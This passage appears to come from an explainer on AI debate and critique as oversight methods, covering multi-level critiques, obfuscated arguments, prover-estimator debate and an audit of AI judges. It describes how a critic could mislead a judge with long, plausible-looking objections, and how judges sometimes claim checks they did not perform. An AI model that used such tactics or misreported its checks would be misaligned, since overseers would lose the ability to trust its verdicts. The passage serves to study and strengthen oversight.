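The results were less consistent when the AI models were better at the tasks than the people judging their work. On maths questions, people scored 44% alone, 69% after reading answers from Qwen2.5-72B and 70% after also reading its critiques. Their score fell to 66% when they also read its critiques of those critiques. Adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons and raised it in the other. Each change amounted to only one to five questions, if each set again had 64.

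When models did all the judging, most gained little or nothing from extra levels, partly because they rarely recovered from shared mistakes. When both answers were wrong, Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, gave the right answer 14% of the time at the first level of criticism. When both inputs were wrong two levels higher, it did so less than 3% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B did so about 1% of the time at every level. Newer models might do better, but an extra critic is of little use if it tends to accept whatever its predecessors agree on.

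Nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the next level. With an assigned critic, a second critic is more likely to help if its job is narrower, like that of the meta-verifier, which checks whether each reported fault exists. The second critic should receive the work and one objection, and check whether the objection is true. Asking it for another overall opinion encourages it to follow the majority.

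### When no single step looks wrong

These procedures all work best when somebody can point to the faulty step. Beth Barnes, who was running debate experiments with people, described an exception in 2020, which is the obfuscated argument. It has so many plausible steps that even an expert who knows its conclusion is false can't find the mistake.

Suppose somebody claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. They divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and say that none contains a factor. The number is actually the product of two 300-digit primes, and the smaller one lies in one of the ranges. A critic can quickly show that the number isn't prime by using a test that doesn't require finding a factor. But finding the range that contains the factor may take more computing power than anyone has. If the rules make the critic choose one range to dispute, it will almost certainly choose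 one that doesn't contain the factor, and lose.

Here, the critic could win by presenting the quick test instead. An argument about a research plan or a long program may have no such test. The judge also can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because sound arguments can be just as long. A critic with an assigned verdict could exploit this difficulty by writing a long objection in which every step looks reasonable.

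In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this problem. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to identify which is false. The prover can challenge these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with one of the smaller claims. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A prover that can't locate the factor can't improve on those estimates.

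However, the method must assume that arguments for true claims are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. The argument about ranges is not stable, because the number is prime if all 1,000 claims are certain, but if each has a 0.1% chance of being false, we should expect one of them to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their stability assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent. Because of these assumptions, a prover may be unable to defend a true claim if every known argument for it is long and fragile.

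This is a mathematical guarantee, and it is unknown whether most important questions have stable arguments. The short exchanges about code and puzzles don't test that. Until someone tests it, a judge that can't break down a long objection should be able to call it unresolved, as in the protocol with witnesses.

### An audit before relying on a judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend two checks before using debate on a new kind of task. The developer first measures whether the critic beats the unaided judge on a small labelled sample, then reads some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. These checks came from the same five pairings that they explain, so nobody knows yet how well they predict results elsewhere. They also need adapting for an assigned verdict, which says nothing about the critic's skill. A fuller audit would take these measurements in order:

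1. **The judge alone.** Collect work of the kind the judge will see, with reliable labels, and record how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect items without a critique.
2. **The critic.** If it chooses its own verdict, compare its accuracy with the judge's. If its verdict is assigned, have experts count how often it names a real and important fault in the incorrect items. If it rarely does, a better judge won't help.
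3. **The judge's response to objections.** Using a test set like the one described earlier, record how often the judge accepts grounded and baseless objections, in both plain and polished versions.
4. **Whether the judge checks.** Alter some witnesses so that they no longer show a fault. In the objection to `largest`, replace the list −3, −1 with 3, 1 and leave the rest unchanged. A judge who tries the list will stop accepting the objection. Read a sample of its reasoning as well, because judges sometimes describe checks that don't match the code.
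5. **The judge under pressure.** If the critic will be able to reply, let it dispute the judge's decisions, and count how many right and wrong ones the judge abandons.

The developer should not rely on the judge if it accepts altered witnesses about as often as real ones, or if its decisions are no better with critiques than without them. The same applies if it accepts baseless objections nearly as often as grounded ones, or if the sample is too small to rule that out.

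Passing those tests may still not be enough when most of the work is good. Suppose a critic with an assigned verdict objects to every answer, and the judge accepts 85% of its objections to wrong answers and 30% of its objections to correct ones. The judge clearly has some ability to tell the two apart, but if only 5% of the answers are wrong, 87% of the objections it accepts will be to correct answers. For an accepted objection to be more likely right than wrong, the judge would have to accept fewer than 4.5% of the objections to correct answers. A test with 100 objections to correct answers could barely establish that the rate is this low. If the judge accepted just two of them, its true rate could still be as high as 7%, and the developer would need a larger test before letting it reject work without human review.
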